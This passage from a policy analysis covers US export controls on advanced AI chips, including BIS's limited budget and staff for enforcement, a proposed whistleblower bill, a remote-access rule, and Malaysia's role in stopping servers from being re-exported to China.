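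Nvidia told Bloomberg that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers no longer need to smuggle Nvidia chips. If that were true, tighter checks on smuggling would cost Nvidia little and give Huawei few new customers. The argument that restrictions push buyers to Huawei is stronger against broad restrictions than against checks on buyers. An honest Malaysian company is unlikely to switch to Huawei just because Dell asks to see its lease, but it might if Nvidia suspends shipments to the whole country.

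### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

Congress gave BIS about $191 million for fiscal 2025, less than a thirteenth of what OBON allegedly spent at Supermicro in two years. With that money and 500 to 600 staff, the agency had to handle licensing and enforcement for every product it controls, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025, CSIS doubted that BIS had the capacity to track nearly every advanced AI chip around the world. It also compared export controls to "speed bumps" that slow China down without stopping it.

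BIS now has to judge licence applications for five more countries and read monthly reports on the exempt sales. The whistleblower bill would give it 60 days to open an investigation into each credible report and require it to update the informant every 30 days. The information from this extra work would be useful only if someone had time to read it. Tang and Tran ask whether American intelligence agencies might now be better placed than BIS to support enforcement.

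It is also unclear how committed BIS is to its newest rule. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS will still have to decide which licences to grant and which server makers to investigate.

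Foreign governments can help with enforcement. Malaysia has told data centres that use advanced chips to follow the American rule, The Rakyat Post reports, and Malaysian officials can visit a site in Johor far more easily than an inspector from Washington. The Commerce Department has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. These threats may encourage cooperation, but Malaysia would still need a law against re-exporting the servers before it could stop a shipment to China at its own border.
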